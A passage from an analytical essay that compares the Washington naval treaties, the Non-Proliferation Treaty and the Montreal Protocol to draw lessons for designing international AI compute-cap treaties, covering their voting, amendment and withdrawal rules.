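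Hughes had suggested a looser rule the day before. Either country would have been able to fortify its islands after notifying the other, which could then cancel the whole naval agreement. The United States could have decided later to fortify Guam, but Japan would have been free to build ships in response.

Japan also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes wanted to scrap. Because an exception for one party upsets a fixed ratio unless its rivals get exceptions too, the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two.

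### How the parties could change the terms

Under Article XXI, any party that thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call the others to a conference. The parties could then amend the treaty "by mutual agreement", which gave each of them a veto. The article also required the United States to arrange a conference on technical developments as soon as possible after August 1931, when the treaty would have been in force for eight years. That conference could consider changes to the treaty but could not impose them.

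Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. A party could end it on that date by giving notice by the end of 1934, or on a later date by giving two years' notice. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five and required them to hold a conference within a year of the notice.

This default was less abrupt than New START's, because the limits continued if nobody acted. It also meant that a government could not leave and build freely while the treaty still bound its rivals. But Japan could not raise its 60 per cent ratio without American consent, and if the United States refused, Japan's only stronger option was to end the whole treaty.

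### London and the ratios for other ships

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could build. According to Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan took particular advantage of this freedom to make up for having fewer capital ships.

Extending the ratios to smaller ships was difficult because France had already objected. When it ratified the treaty, France declared that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each power's maritime interests and could not apply to other types of ship. France and Italy refused to take part in a 1927 conference in Geneva, which failed to reach agreement on smaller ships.

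The United States, Britain and Japan reached agreement in London on 22 April 1930. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept its limits on smaller ships. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the tonnages:

| Type of ship | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
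| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Japan's total was 1,290 tons short of 70 per cent, less than the weight of one large destroyer. The 60 per cent ratio for heavy cruisers was also less restrictive at first. The United States planned to complete only 15 of its 18 heavy cruisers by 1935, and agreed to finish the rest no faster than one a year from 1936 to 1938. Until 1936, therefore, Japan could have about 72 per cent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage. The United States would not have its full advantage until two years after the London treaty expired.

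The London treaty also partly addressed the danger that outsiders would build ships. If a state outside the new limits built ships that threatened a party's security, that party could increase its own tonnage if it notified the others and gave its reasons. The others could then increase theirs in proportion. If Britain raised its destroyer tonnage by 10 per cent in response to French building, Japan and the United States could each do the same. The limits could therefore rise without a vote, and the parties kept their right to the same ratio.

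The three powers extended the halt on building capital ships to the end of 1936 and took nine more out of their battle fleets. This brought Japan down to nine ships and Britain and the United States to 15 each, years ahead of the original schedule.

So the parties had revised the system and given Japan nearly the share it wanted in smaller ships, but the revision was a political disaster in Tokyo. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a newspaper report that Admiral Kato Kanji, chief of the naval staff and no relation to the negotiator of 1922, objected to the heavy-cruiser ratio and the limits on new submarines. He tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. The navy then claimed that the government had violated the emperor's right of supreme command by signing. The government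 ratified the treaty, but its opponents now objected on constitutional as well as military grounds.

### The demand for a common upper limit

The London treaty required a new conference in 1935, and its terms were not to prejudice any party's position there. Early in 1934 Atherton, an American diplomat in London, reported that the British prime minister was already asking what to do if Japan got no change in the ratio and considered itself free to build.

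Secretary of State Hull (1934) confirmed in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* that the American government received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934. This was two days before the deadline for giving notice to end the treaty in 1936. In the accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or severely limit offensive warships. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would.

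Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a common upper limit for every navy. Norman H. Davis, the head of the American delegation, described this as changing 5-5-3 to either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5 (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). Based on the capital-ship totals of 1922, a limit of 315,000 tons would require the United States and Britain to scrap 210,000 tons each, while a limit of 525,000 tons would let Japan build 210,000 more. Japan hoped for a low limit and said it was willing to scrap ships of its own.

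The United States replied on 15 January 1936 in a statement that Davis sent home the same day in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He argued that a common limit was itself a ratio, one of parity, and that equal navies would not make countries equally secure. If the United States needed to keep two fifths of its fleet in the Atlantic, its Pacific fleet would equal Japan's under the 5:3 ratio, but under parity Japan would have five ships there for every three American ones.

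Davis instead offered to reduce all the fleets proportionally, which would still have left Japan with a smaller share. The United States was willing to revise the tonnage, but Japan wanted to revise the ranking, so each side could easily make offers that were of no use to the other.

Japan left the conference the same day. *Japan Withdraws*, a press report from that week in Papers Past, says Japan's spokesman blamed the other powers' refusal to concede equality. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty in March that kept limits on the size and guns of individual ships but dropped the totals and ratios. Davis told the Senate that Japan had denounced the Washington treaty for its rigidity and that a more flexible one might last longer. The new treaty had little chance to do so because Europe was at war by September 1939.

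When the ratios expired, Japan gained the freedom to build ships, but the freeze on fortifications, the term it had worked hardest to get, expired with them. Britain proposed renewing the freeze separately in 1936. Although their own generals thought the Philippines impossible to defend, the American officials in Pell's record refused, because they had conceded the freeze as part of a wider settlement that Japan had now abandoned.

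### Whether easier revision would have saved the treaty

Resentment of the ratio mattered. Kato Tomosaburo warned in 1921 that 60 per cent would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people", and Saito's message attacked the ratio system. But Japan got almost exactly 70 per cent for smaller ships in 1930, and opposition to the treaties still grew. This suggests that the number was not the main problem, and that a gradual rise to 70 per cent might not have kept Japan in. By 1934 Japan wanted parity, which the United States thought would give Japan superiority in its own waters. A voting rule strong enough to impose parity on the United States would probably have made it leave instead.

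Japanese politics explains the timing better. The navy had been divided since the Washington conference. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces how naval staff officers increasingly opposed the Navy Ministry's policy of limitation, until the two sides clashed violently over the London treaty. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity campaigns, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after that treaty and Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. From mid-1933 it tried to regain control by joining the debate openly. In December 1934 the American ambassador warned that the armed forces could override the government (Grew, 1934, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*).

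If this explanation is right, more frequent revision could have done harm, because each conference gave officers a chance to attack the civilians and admirals who compromised. A longer guarantee would have given them fewer chances, though it might also have made the eventual break more bitter.

Japan had also come to doubt American resolve. Grew believed that Japan based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build all the ships the treaties allowed. Japan had accepted a 60 per cent ratio in 1921 because it expected to do worse in a race. By 1934 the Depression and American isolationism had made a race look less dangerous, although the United States still had far more industry. Grew recommended that the United States build up to the treaty limits. He guessed that Japan, which was already spending about 47 per cent of its budget on the army and navy, would then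 compromise.

Maurer and Maurer argue that after Japan left the treaty, President Franklin Roosevelt first tried to persuade it to return by showing restraint, then ordered a fleet in the late 1930s that Japan could not match. Japan attacked in 1941 while it still had a head start. This resembles the commitment problem in the earlier bargaining example, in which a state that expects to fall behind has a reason to act before that happens. Revising the ratio would not have removed Japan's reason to attack early.

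A different criticism is that the limits moved competition into other weapons. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, the historian Ernest May recalls Hedley Bull's argument that limits on big-gun ships encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines. The treaty also capped carriers, but Somogyi and Blanton note that most of the allowance was unused in 1922, which gave navies a reason to convert unfinished battlecruisers into carriers.

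With easier revision, such as a quick vote to add a new class of ship, the parties might not have needed eight years to limit cruisers. But gaps in the treaty's limits don't explain why Japan left, because Japan gave notice after the London treaty had closed most of them for the three largest navies. The best argument for easier revision is therefore that it would have made the treaty more effective while it lasted. There is much less reason to think it would have kept Japan in after 1934.

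### What the naval treaties can teach about AI

*AI Dialogue with China*, a 2026 paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses the naval treaty to argue against signing binding AI limits with China. It appeared a week before a planned summit between Trump and Xi. The paper supports talks, voluntary norms and channels for managing crises, but warns that under binding limits one side could leave and build what it liked, while years of compliance had left the other poorly prepared. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly building a huge weapons programme, and argues that both agreements failed because compliance was hard to verify and defection carried little penalty.

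The naval history supports only part of this. Japan gave notice in 1934, but the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936 and then ended for every party. R Street instead writes that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction. Verification was also not the main problem, since Japan announced its departure in writing two years in advance. American shipbuilding was slow largely because Congress and successive presidents had chosen not to build up to the limits.

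R Street's claim about the effect on planning is better supported. Goldstein and Maurer also argue that the treaty system contributed to Britain and the United States rearming too slowly. In 1936 the two countries kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships without Japan, which began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the next year. An AI treaty could reduce this danger by copying the rule that one party's notice to withdraw eventually frees all the others. However, two years' notice would be very long for AI, and a state might use the time to prepare in secret.

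R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Chips are a partial equivalent, since inspectors could count those in large, declared data centres. Even tonnage needed a common definition, because navies measured their ships differently. The 1922 treaty therefore defined a standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully manned and armed but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers.

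A count of chips would be a poorer measure of AI capability than a count of battleships was of naval strength. A battleship's size and guns remained a rough guide to its strength for many years, but the same chips can do more as algorithms improve. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the rate MIRI uses, the same chips would be about 6,600 times as effective after eight years, the period the Washington treaty allowed before its technical conference.

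Better algorithms could also undermine a fixed ratio. Suppose a treaty allowed China three chips for every five American ones. At the same rate of progress, China could make up the difference with algorithms less than six months ahead of America's, and it would fall further behind if its algorithms were worse. A chip ratio would therefore protect the leading state's position much less reliably than the naval ratio did. It could still cause as much resentment, because the public would see the 5:3 ratio in the treaty but not the algorithms.

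Bull's point about substitutes applies to AI better than R Street's point about withdrawal. Limits on training would encourage algorithmic research and heavier use of existing models, just as limits on battleships made cruisers more attractive. Negotiators would need a quick way to extend the rules to these substitutes, but each extension could reopen the argument about shares, as happened in London.

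The two sides would also need a reason to accept unequal terms. Japan accepted 60 per cent because it expected to lose a race and got the freeze on fortifications. In a US-Chinese slowdown, China may be less pessimistic about a race, but exchanging a lower ratio for another concession is still a useful model. A leading state could keep more chips in return for giving up something its rival fears, such as the use of its most capable models in military planning. Negotiators would have to decide whether that promise should still apply if the ratio ended.

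## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its two classes of states

The ratios of the Washington Naval Treaty lapsed in 1936 because one dissatisfied power gave notice. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has kept a more unequal arrangement in place since 1970. It divides its parties into two classes. States in the larger class promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the treaty sets no ratios or limits on how many the states in the smaller class may own.

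### A class defined by a date

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. China first tested a bomb in October 1964, little more than two years before the cutoff. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

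The definition depends on a state's history, not on whether it has nuclear weapons now. Under a literal reading, Britain would still be a nuclear-weapon state after scrapping its last warhead. South Africa secretly built a small arsenal, dismantled it and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

States in the larger class must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Under Article VI, every party must negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race "at an early date" and towards nuclear disarmament.

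The non-nuclear states make the firmer commitment in this bargain. A non-nuclear state gives up weapons as soon as it joins, and inspectors check on it. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm has no deadline and no inspectors. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that Article VI requires states to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. This is a stricter duty than the court later found in Bolivia's case against Chile, but nobody can enforce it.

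### How an amendment would have to pass

Article VIII sets out four steps for changing the text:

1. Any party may send a proposed amendment to the United States, Britain and Russia, which circulate it to the others.
2. If a third of the parties ask for a conference, those three governments must call one. The treaty has 191 parties, so this takes 64.
3. A majority of all the parties, or 96, must vote for the amendment. The majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that was on the IAEA's board when the text went out.
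4. A majority of the parties must then ratify the amendment, and the same states must all be among them. It binds only the parties that ratify it.

An amendment to abolish the privileged class, or to move the 1967 date so that India could join it, could therefore win 190 votes and still fail because France opposed it. Even if all five nuclear-weapon states voted in favour, any one of them could stop the amendment by not ratifying it, and ratification by the United States would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

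The rule also gives other members of the IAEA's board a temporary veto. The board has 35 seats, and the five nuclear powers normally hold five of them, so any one of up to 30 other parties can block a given amendment. Some seats go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, such as Japan and Canada. A state keeps its veto over an amendment even if it leaves the board after the text goes out. No amendment has ever passed under this procedure, and the five-yearly review conferences cannot change the text.

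### The one decision without a veto

The non-nuclear states did get one chance to decide by majority how long the treaty would last. In the 1960s the two superpowers wanted a treaty with no end date, but Italy, Switzerland and others refused to commit permanently without firmer guarantees of disarmament. As a compromise, Article X called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed only a simple majority of the parties, and the nuclear-weapon states had no veto.

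Although the conference could not change the two classes of states, it could make their continuation depend on further votes. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, du Preez (2026), who was a member of the South African delegation, describes how his colleagues set out the options. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) records who supported each one.

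| Option | What happens after the next period | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | No further decision is needed | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and most of their allies |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends | Nigeria, which also said that the treaty should not lapse |
| Successive periods, automatic | The treaty continues unless a majority stops it | Some non-aligned states |
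| Successive periods, by vote | The treaty ends unless a majority renews it | Some non-aligned states; South African diplomats at first |
| Successive periods, with conditions | Renewal depends on agreed steps towards disarmament | Indonesia, in its original proposal |
| A repeat of the 1995 choice | A new conference picks from the same options | Venezuela and Kenya |

Non-aligned states, those outside the Cold War alliances, wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests and another banning the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs. They also asked for binding promises that nuclear powers would not attack them with nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute reports that they wanted a timetable for eliminating the weapons as well. Several Arab states opposed extending the NPT indefinitely unless Israel joined it.

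The approaching decision gave the nuclear powers a reason to make concessions. In January 1995 the United States stopped asking for a right to leave the test ban after ten years. On 6 April, 11 days before the conference opened, Britain and France gave up their demand for exceptions to the ban. On 11 April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution on security assurances for non-nuclear states.

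The United States also campaigned hard for votes, as Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) show in *A subtle call to greatness*. The decision needed a majority of all the parties, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against extension. Only 84 of 140 parties had attended the previous review conference, in 1990, and at that turnout an extension would have needed 71 of the 84 votes. American officials got the 1995 conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states have diplomats, and the US Department of Energy paid for a delegate from Palau to fly in. President Bill Clinton sent stern messages to Egypt and to Mexico, which the United States had just helped to rescue from a financial crisis.

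American officials further weakened their opponents' position by arguing that the treaty would continue if the conference failed to agree. Article X does not cover that case, but if the Americans were right, the non-nuclear states could not threaten to let the treaty lapse by withholding their votes.

South Africa proposed the compromise. Its deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, decided that the treaty was too important to risk and suggested extending it indefinitely and adopting a set of principles for judging progress. Craig and colleagues point to South Africa's need for American investment as an influence, but du Preez found no evidence that American pressure changed Mbeki's mind.

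The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopted three decisions without a vote on 11 May 1995, according to its *Final Document* (1995). The first kept review conferences at five-year intervals and added preparatory meetings in the years between. The second called for a test-ban treaty by 1996, immediate negotiations on fissile material for nuclear weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. The third extended the treaty indefinitely because a majority supported doing so. A separate resolution supported a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

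Whether a majority favoured indefinite extension is still disputed. Du Preez cites estimates, based on speeches, that only 63 to 73 delegations favoured it unconditionally, and thinks many states that had signed Canada's proposal for unconditional indefinite extension would have voted against it. But the Final Document lists more than 100 sponsors of that proposal, well over half the parties. Sponsors could still have voted against it, but dozens would have had to do so. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, later wrote that an overwhelming majority had favoured indefinite extension (Dhanapala (2000)).

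### Whether they gave up their leverage

The three decisions did not have equal force. According to the Acronym Institute, the chief American negotiator, Thomas Graham, told reporters that the extension was legally binding and the other two decisions only politically binding. Indonesia's ambassador insisted that all three were equally important and formed a package. But if the nuclear powers broke their part of the package, the other states could not revoke the extension.

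China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the conference's decision, and in June France announced that it would resume testing. Both signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Negotiations on material for bombs have still not begun. Craig and colleagues conclude that the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage for promises that nobody could enforce.

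The timing supports this view, since the nuclear powers conceded the most just before the decision. But repeated votes probably would not have kept producing concessions, because the non-nuclear states would have been threatening to end a treaty that also stops their neighbours from building bombs. As in the earlier bargaining example, a threat to leave is weak if the state making it would lose heavily by leaving. Egypt might want to put pressure on Washington, but it would hardly want to free Iran and Saudi Arabia from their promises.

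Du Preez also objects that with 25-year periods, the parties might have been unable to renew the treaty at all. They would have faced the next decision at the 2022 review conference, which met during the war in Ukraine and could not agree on a final document. That risk was greatest under the option that required a vote to renew. Automatic renewal unless a majority objected was probably the best option on offer for the non-nuclear states, because it would have kept some leverage with much less risk.

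### The ban treaty and the failure of 2026

Since they could not amend the NPT, many non-nuclear states wrote another treaty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has one class of members, and none of them may develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. States adopted it on 7 July 2017 and it took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. A nuclear-armed state could join, but the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) would require it to remove its weapons by a deadline and report on its progress until it had finished.

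The new treaty avoided the nuclear powers' veto but does not bind them. Its parties held their first review conference in New York in the week to 4 December 2026. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, counts 75 parties and notes that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The conference still agreed on a programme to help victims of nuclear tests.

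In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running, after 2015 and 2022. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States and Israel had attacked. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward for adoption.

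By then the draft had become much easier for the nuclear powers to accept. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists language that negotiators had removed or weakened, including a principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific commitments. The United States, China and Russia spent much of the conference accusing one another over their arsenals and nuclear tests, but they cooperated to protect their shared position. Adopting even the original draft would not have changed the treaty's text. The next review conference is due in 2031.

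### Why the frozen classes may have made the world safer

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, and joined the treaty as non-nuclear states.

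The treaty only partly explains why most of its members have no nuclear weapons. Many never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection or gave in to American pressure. Craig and colleagues argue that American dominance after the Cold War explains much of the rush to join in the 1990s. The treaty still helped, because a government considering a bomb could see that its neighbours had accepted inspections.

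The fixed date helps limit the spread of nuclear weapons by removing a reward for building them. If the parties moved it to 1999 to admit India and Pakistan, which both tested weapons in 1998, other governments would learn that a state could build a bomb, endure some years of sanctions and then gain legal recognition. Iran or Saudi Arabia might start preparing for the next change. Reopening the classes could therefore lead more states to seek nuclear weapons, even if the change seemed fair.

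South Africa made a similar case in 1995. Its foreign minister accepted that criticism of the treaty's inequality was valid, but said that states should not undermine the security the treaty provided. The argument carried some weight because South Africa had destroyed its own nuclear weapons.

The freeze has been incomplete. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, although it remained outside the treaty and kept its weapons. India obtained much of what Article IV offers without accepting the restrictions that bind other states. The exporters changed the value of membership without amending the text, and the non-nuclear parties had no vote on the change as parties to the treaty.

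### Miotti's compute cap

Andrea Miotti, then at the London AI company Conjecture, drew on the NPT for the draft AI treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The draft adopts the NPT's promises of good-faith negotiation and shared benefits, and much of its withdrawal clause, but lengthens the notice period from three months to six. Every party would have to ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the cap MIRI later chose, and regulate those above 10^21.

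Miotti's draft treaty does not divide states into two classes as the NPT does. Its ban has no cut-off date and covers developing, possessing and using large models for civilian or military purposes. GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling when Miotti wrote the draft, had probably taken about 20 times the permitted compute. Read literally, the treaty would have required the United States to withdraw it. The draft therefore resembles the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons more than the NPT. As with that treaty, the states that would give up the most might not sign, because they have the least reason to.

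MIRI's draft is closer to the NPT in this respect, because it lets existing models keep running. A model trained before the treaty would have a legal status that no later model of the same size could get, much as states that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 have a status that India can't get. However, better algorithms would probably erode the older model's advantage, whereas an old warhead is still a formidable weapon.

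Miotti's rules for revision are much less developed than the NPT's. The draft gives no voting rule for the yearly meetings that would review the thresholds. A future international agency would adjust the thresholds, and could lift the cap if it found "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create this agency. If they failed, there would be no clear procedure for changing the cap. The draft has no general article on amendments, so the default rules of the Vienna Convention would apply.

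If the agency were created, its voting rule would matter more than anything in the draft. Giving the United States and China each a veto on its board would recreate the NPT's two classes of states, even though all states had accepted the same cap. A simple majority rule would avoid this but might deter those two governments from joining, as it might under MIRI's website draft. Miotti's treaty would take effect after two ratifications, whereas the NPT needed 43, so the first parties could be two states with no large AI developers.

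### Whether one laboratory should be exempt

A related paper, "Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)" (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed a single, highly secure international laboratory that would develop advanced AI while everyone else observed a moratorium. Miotti's treaty does not mention the consortium or expressly exempt anyone from the cap. It would make the agency responsible for research on "highly powerful" AI and how to control it, but does not specify whether that research could exceed the cap.

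Supporters of an exemption can point out that somebody has to learn how to control powerful systems. The agency could hardly gather compelling evidence that superintelligence is safe if nobody may build anything close to it. One laboratory would also be easier to guard than a dozen competing companies, and it would have no rivals to race against.

Opponents reply that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build such systems safely, whoever builds them. Guards and locked doors that keep thieves out may not contain a superintelligence. If the cap is low enough to be clearly safe, governments will want exceptions for their own important projects. If it is high enough that models just above it might be dangerous, the international laboratory should not exceed it either. They also think a rule without exceptions is easier to defend in public, because it is simpler to argue that these systems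 are too dangerous for anyone to build than that they are too dangerous for some to build.

The objection is strongest against a laboratory that tries to build superintelligence soon after the treaty begins. It is weaker against one that goes slightly above the cap, then studies the result and publishes the findings before going further. Even that laboratory would create two classes of states. Its members would learn how to train models that other states could not legally train, and its host country might be able to seize the building. In MacAskill's plan, membership of the project would separate the two classes, as the 1967 date does in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Opening membership to every state would reduce the inequality, but it would also give more governments a chance to steal the models.

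### AI haves and have-nots

In 1995 Indonesia warned that extending the treaty indefinitely would permanently divide the world into nuclear "haves and have-nots". Critics of AI limits raise a similar objection. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) predicts that most countries will reject binding rules if the states with advanced AI seem to be stopping others from catching up.

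Stauffacher would confine binding rules to extreme risks and apply them only to systems above roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show advanced capabilities. Most countries have no developer near that level, so they would lose little at first. In exchange, they would get shared regional computing centres, money for training people and help with adapting open models, which anyone may download and modify. He models this exchange on Article IV of the NPT, but warns that much of the developing world thinks the nuclear powers never fully delivered their side of it. He therefore wants the help to be funded and to come early.

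AI may be easier to share than nuclear technology. A reactor takes years to build, while a government can copy a finished model in hours, though it needs chips and electricity to run it. But a copied model can't be recalled, and the states with the best models will be least willing to share the ones other countries most want. If they offer only older or weaker models, those countries may regard the exchange much as they regard Article IV.

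The countries waiting for access could ask for a right to suspend the cap if the promised help failed to arrive. This would give them the kind of leverage that the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, but it would have the same weakness, because if the cap protects everyone from a catastrophe, suspending it would endanger them too. It would be better to make the leading states pay into a fund before the treaty takes effect, so that other countries would not have to threaten the cap to get the promised help.

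## The Montreal Protocol and limits that can be changed by vote

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, any one of five states can block an amendment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets a large majority tighten many of its limits, and the changes bind even the states that voted against them. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it began with unequal terms, but it set dates by which most of the inequality would end. These features make it an attractive model for a compute cap.

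The ozone layer shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet radiation. Much of the damage to it came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed its parties to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits. The limits took effect in 1989, and the parties still amend the protocol through the convention's procedure.

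### Adjustments and amendments

Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties can adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already lists. Expert panels review the science and technology at least every four years. Governments must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The adjustment binds every party without ratification, normally six months after formal notice.

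Suppose 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries. An adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 21 from the other 40 parties. Any 51 parties could therefore block it, as could any 20 of those 40, but no state could do so alone. The parties appear never to have held such a vote, though the possibility of one probably makes it easier to reach consensus.

The original voting rule favoured the largest users of the chemicals. According to HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the text of an amendment agreed in London, replaced this requirement with the two majorities. This was an awkward way to change a voting rule, because an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

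Adding a new chemical requires an amendment. If consensus fails, the protocol's parties can adopt one by a two-thirds majority of those voting, under *Article 9* of the 1985 convention (Ozone Secretariat). The amendment normally takes effect once two thirds of all the parties have ratified it, and only for those that have. A clause in the 1987 protocol seemed to let the parties add a chemical by a two-thirds vote alone, but the London amendment deleted it.

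The London meeting of June 1990 adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991 (HMSO, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1991), but the amendment had to wait for ratifications and took effect on 10 August 1992. The meeting also asked for a review of the amendment procedure to speed it up (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision II/16*). The convention's parties later decided that there was no need (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision III/3*).

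However, a state that has not accepted an amendment's limits on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, and the parties must eventually ban trade in it with that state.

### How the CFC limit reached zero

The 1987 protocol froze each richer country's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level, then required cuts of 20 per cent from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The parties replaced this schedule twice by adjustment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990) and *Annex I* (1992). The table gives the consumption each schedule allowed, as a percentage of the 1986 level.

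| Year | 1987 schedule | 1990 schedule | 1992 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

From 1994 to 2000, the first schedule would have let a country consume a total of 4.85 times its 1986 consumption. The second would have allowed 2.45 times the 1986 level, and the third allowed half the 1986 level, apart from exemptions for essential uses. Two adjustments had cut the allowance for those years by about nine tenths. The 1990 schedule was temporarily looser than the first because it replaced the 20 per cent cut due in 1993 with a much larger one in 1995.

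New evidence helped persuade governments. In March 1988 a panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced the same month that it would stop producing them. Substitutes also improved, partly because of the treaty. In Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), the environmental lawyer Durwood Zaelke argues that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes, because the manufacturers could see when the market for the old chemicals would shrink.

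The 1987 protocol also made tightening the default. Its 50 per cent cut would take effect unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A country that opposed the cut therefore needed a large coalition to stop it. An AI treaty could follow this precedent by including future cuts in its text, which would prevent the drift that a veto could cause under MIRI's November draft.

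The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Most tightened the limits, sometimes only slightly. In 1995 the parties reduced one part of the formula for the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are less damaging substitutes for CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent of earlier CFC use (Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The 2018 adjustment loosened the rules a little by allowing small quantities of HCFCs for more purposes, including making rocket engines.

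Halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, have proved hard to replace in some uses. Richer countries had to stop producing them in 1994, except for essential uses and some supplies for developing countries. In July 2026 governments were still discussing the use of one halon in aircraft, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

### Later deadlines and a fund for poorer countries

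An equal percentage cut would have frozen a very unequal starting position, because poor countries used few CFCs and expected to need more refrigerators. The protocol therefore let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years as long as its use stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. A country using 0.05 kilograms per person could in principle have increased its use almost sixfold.

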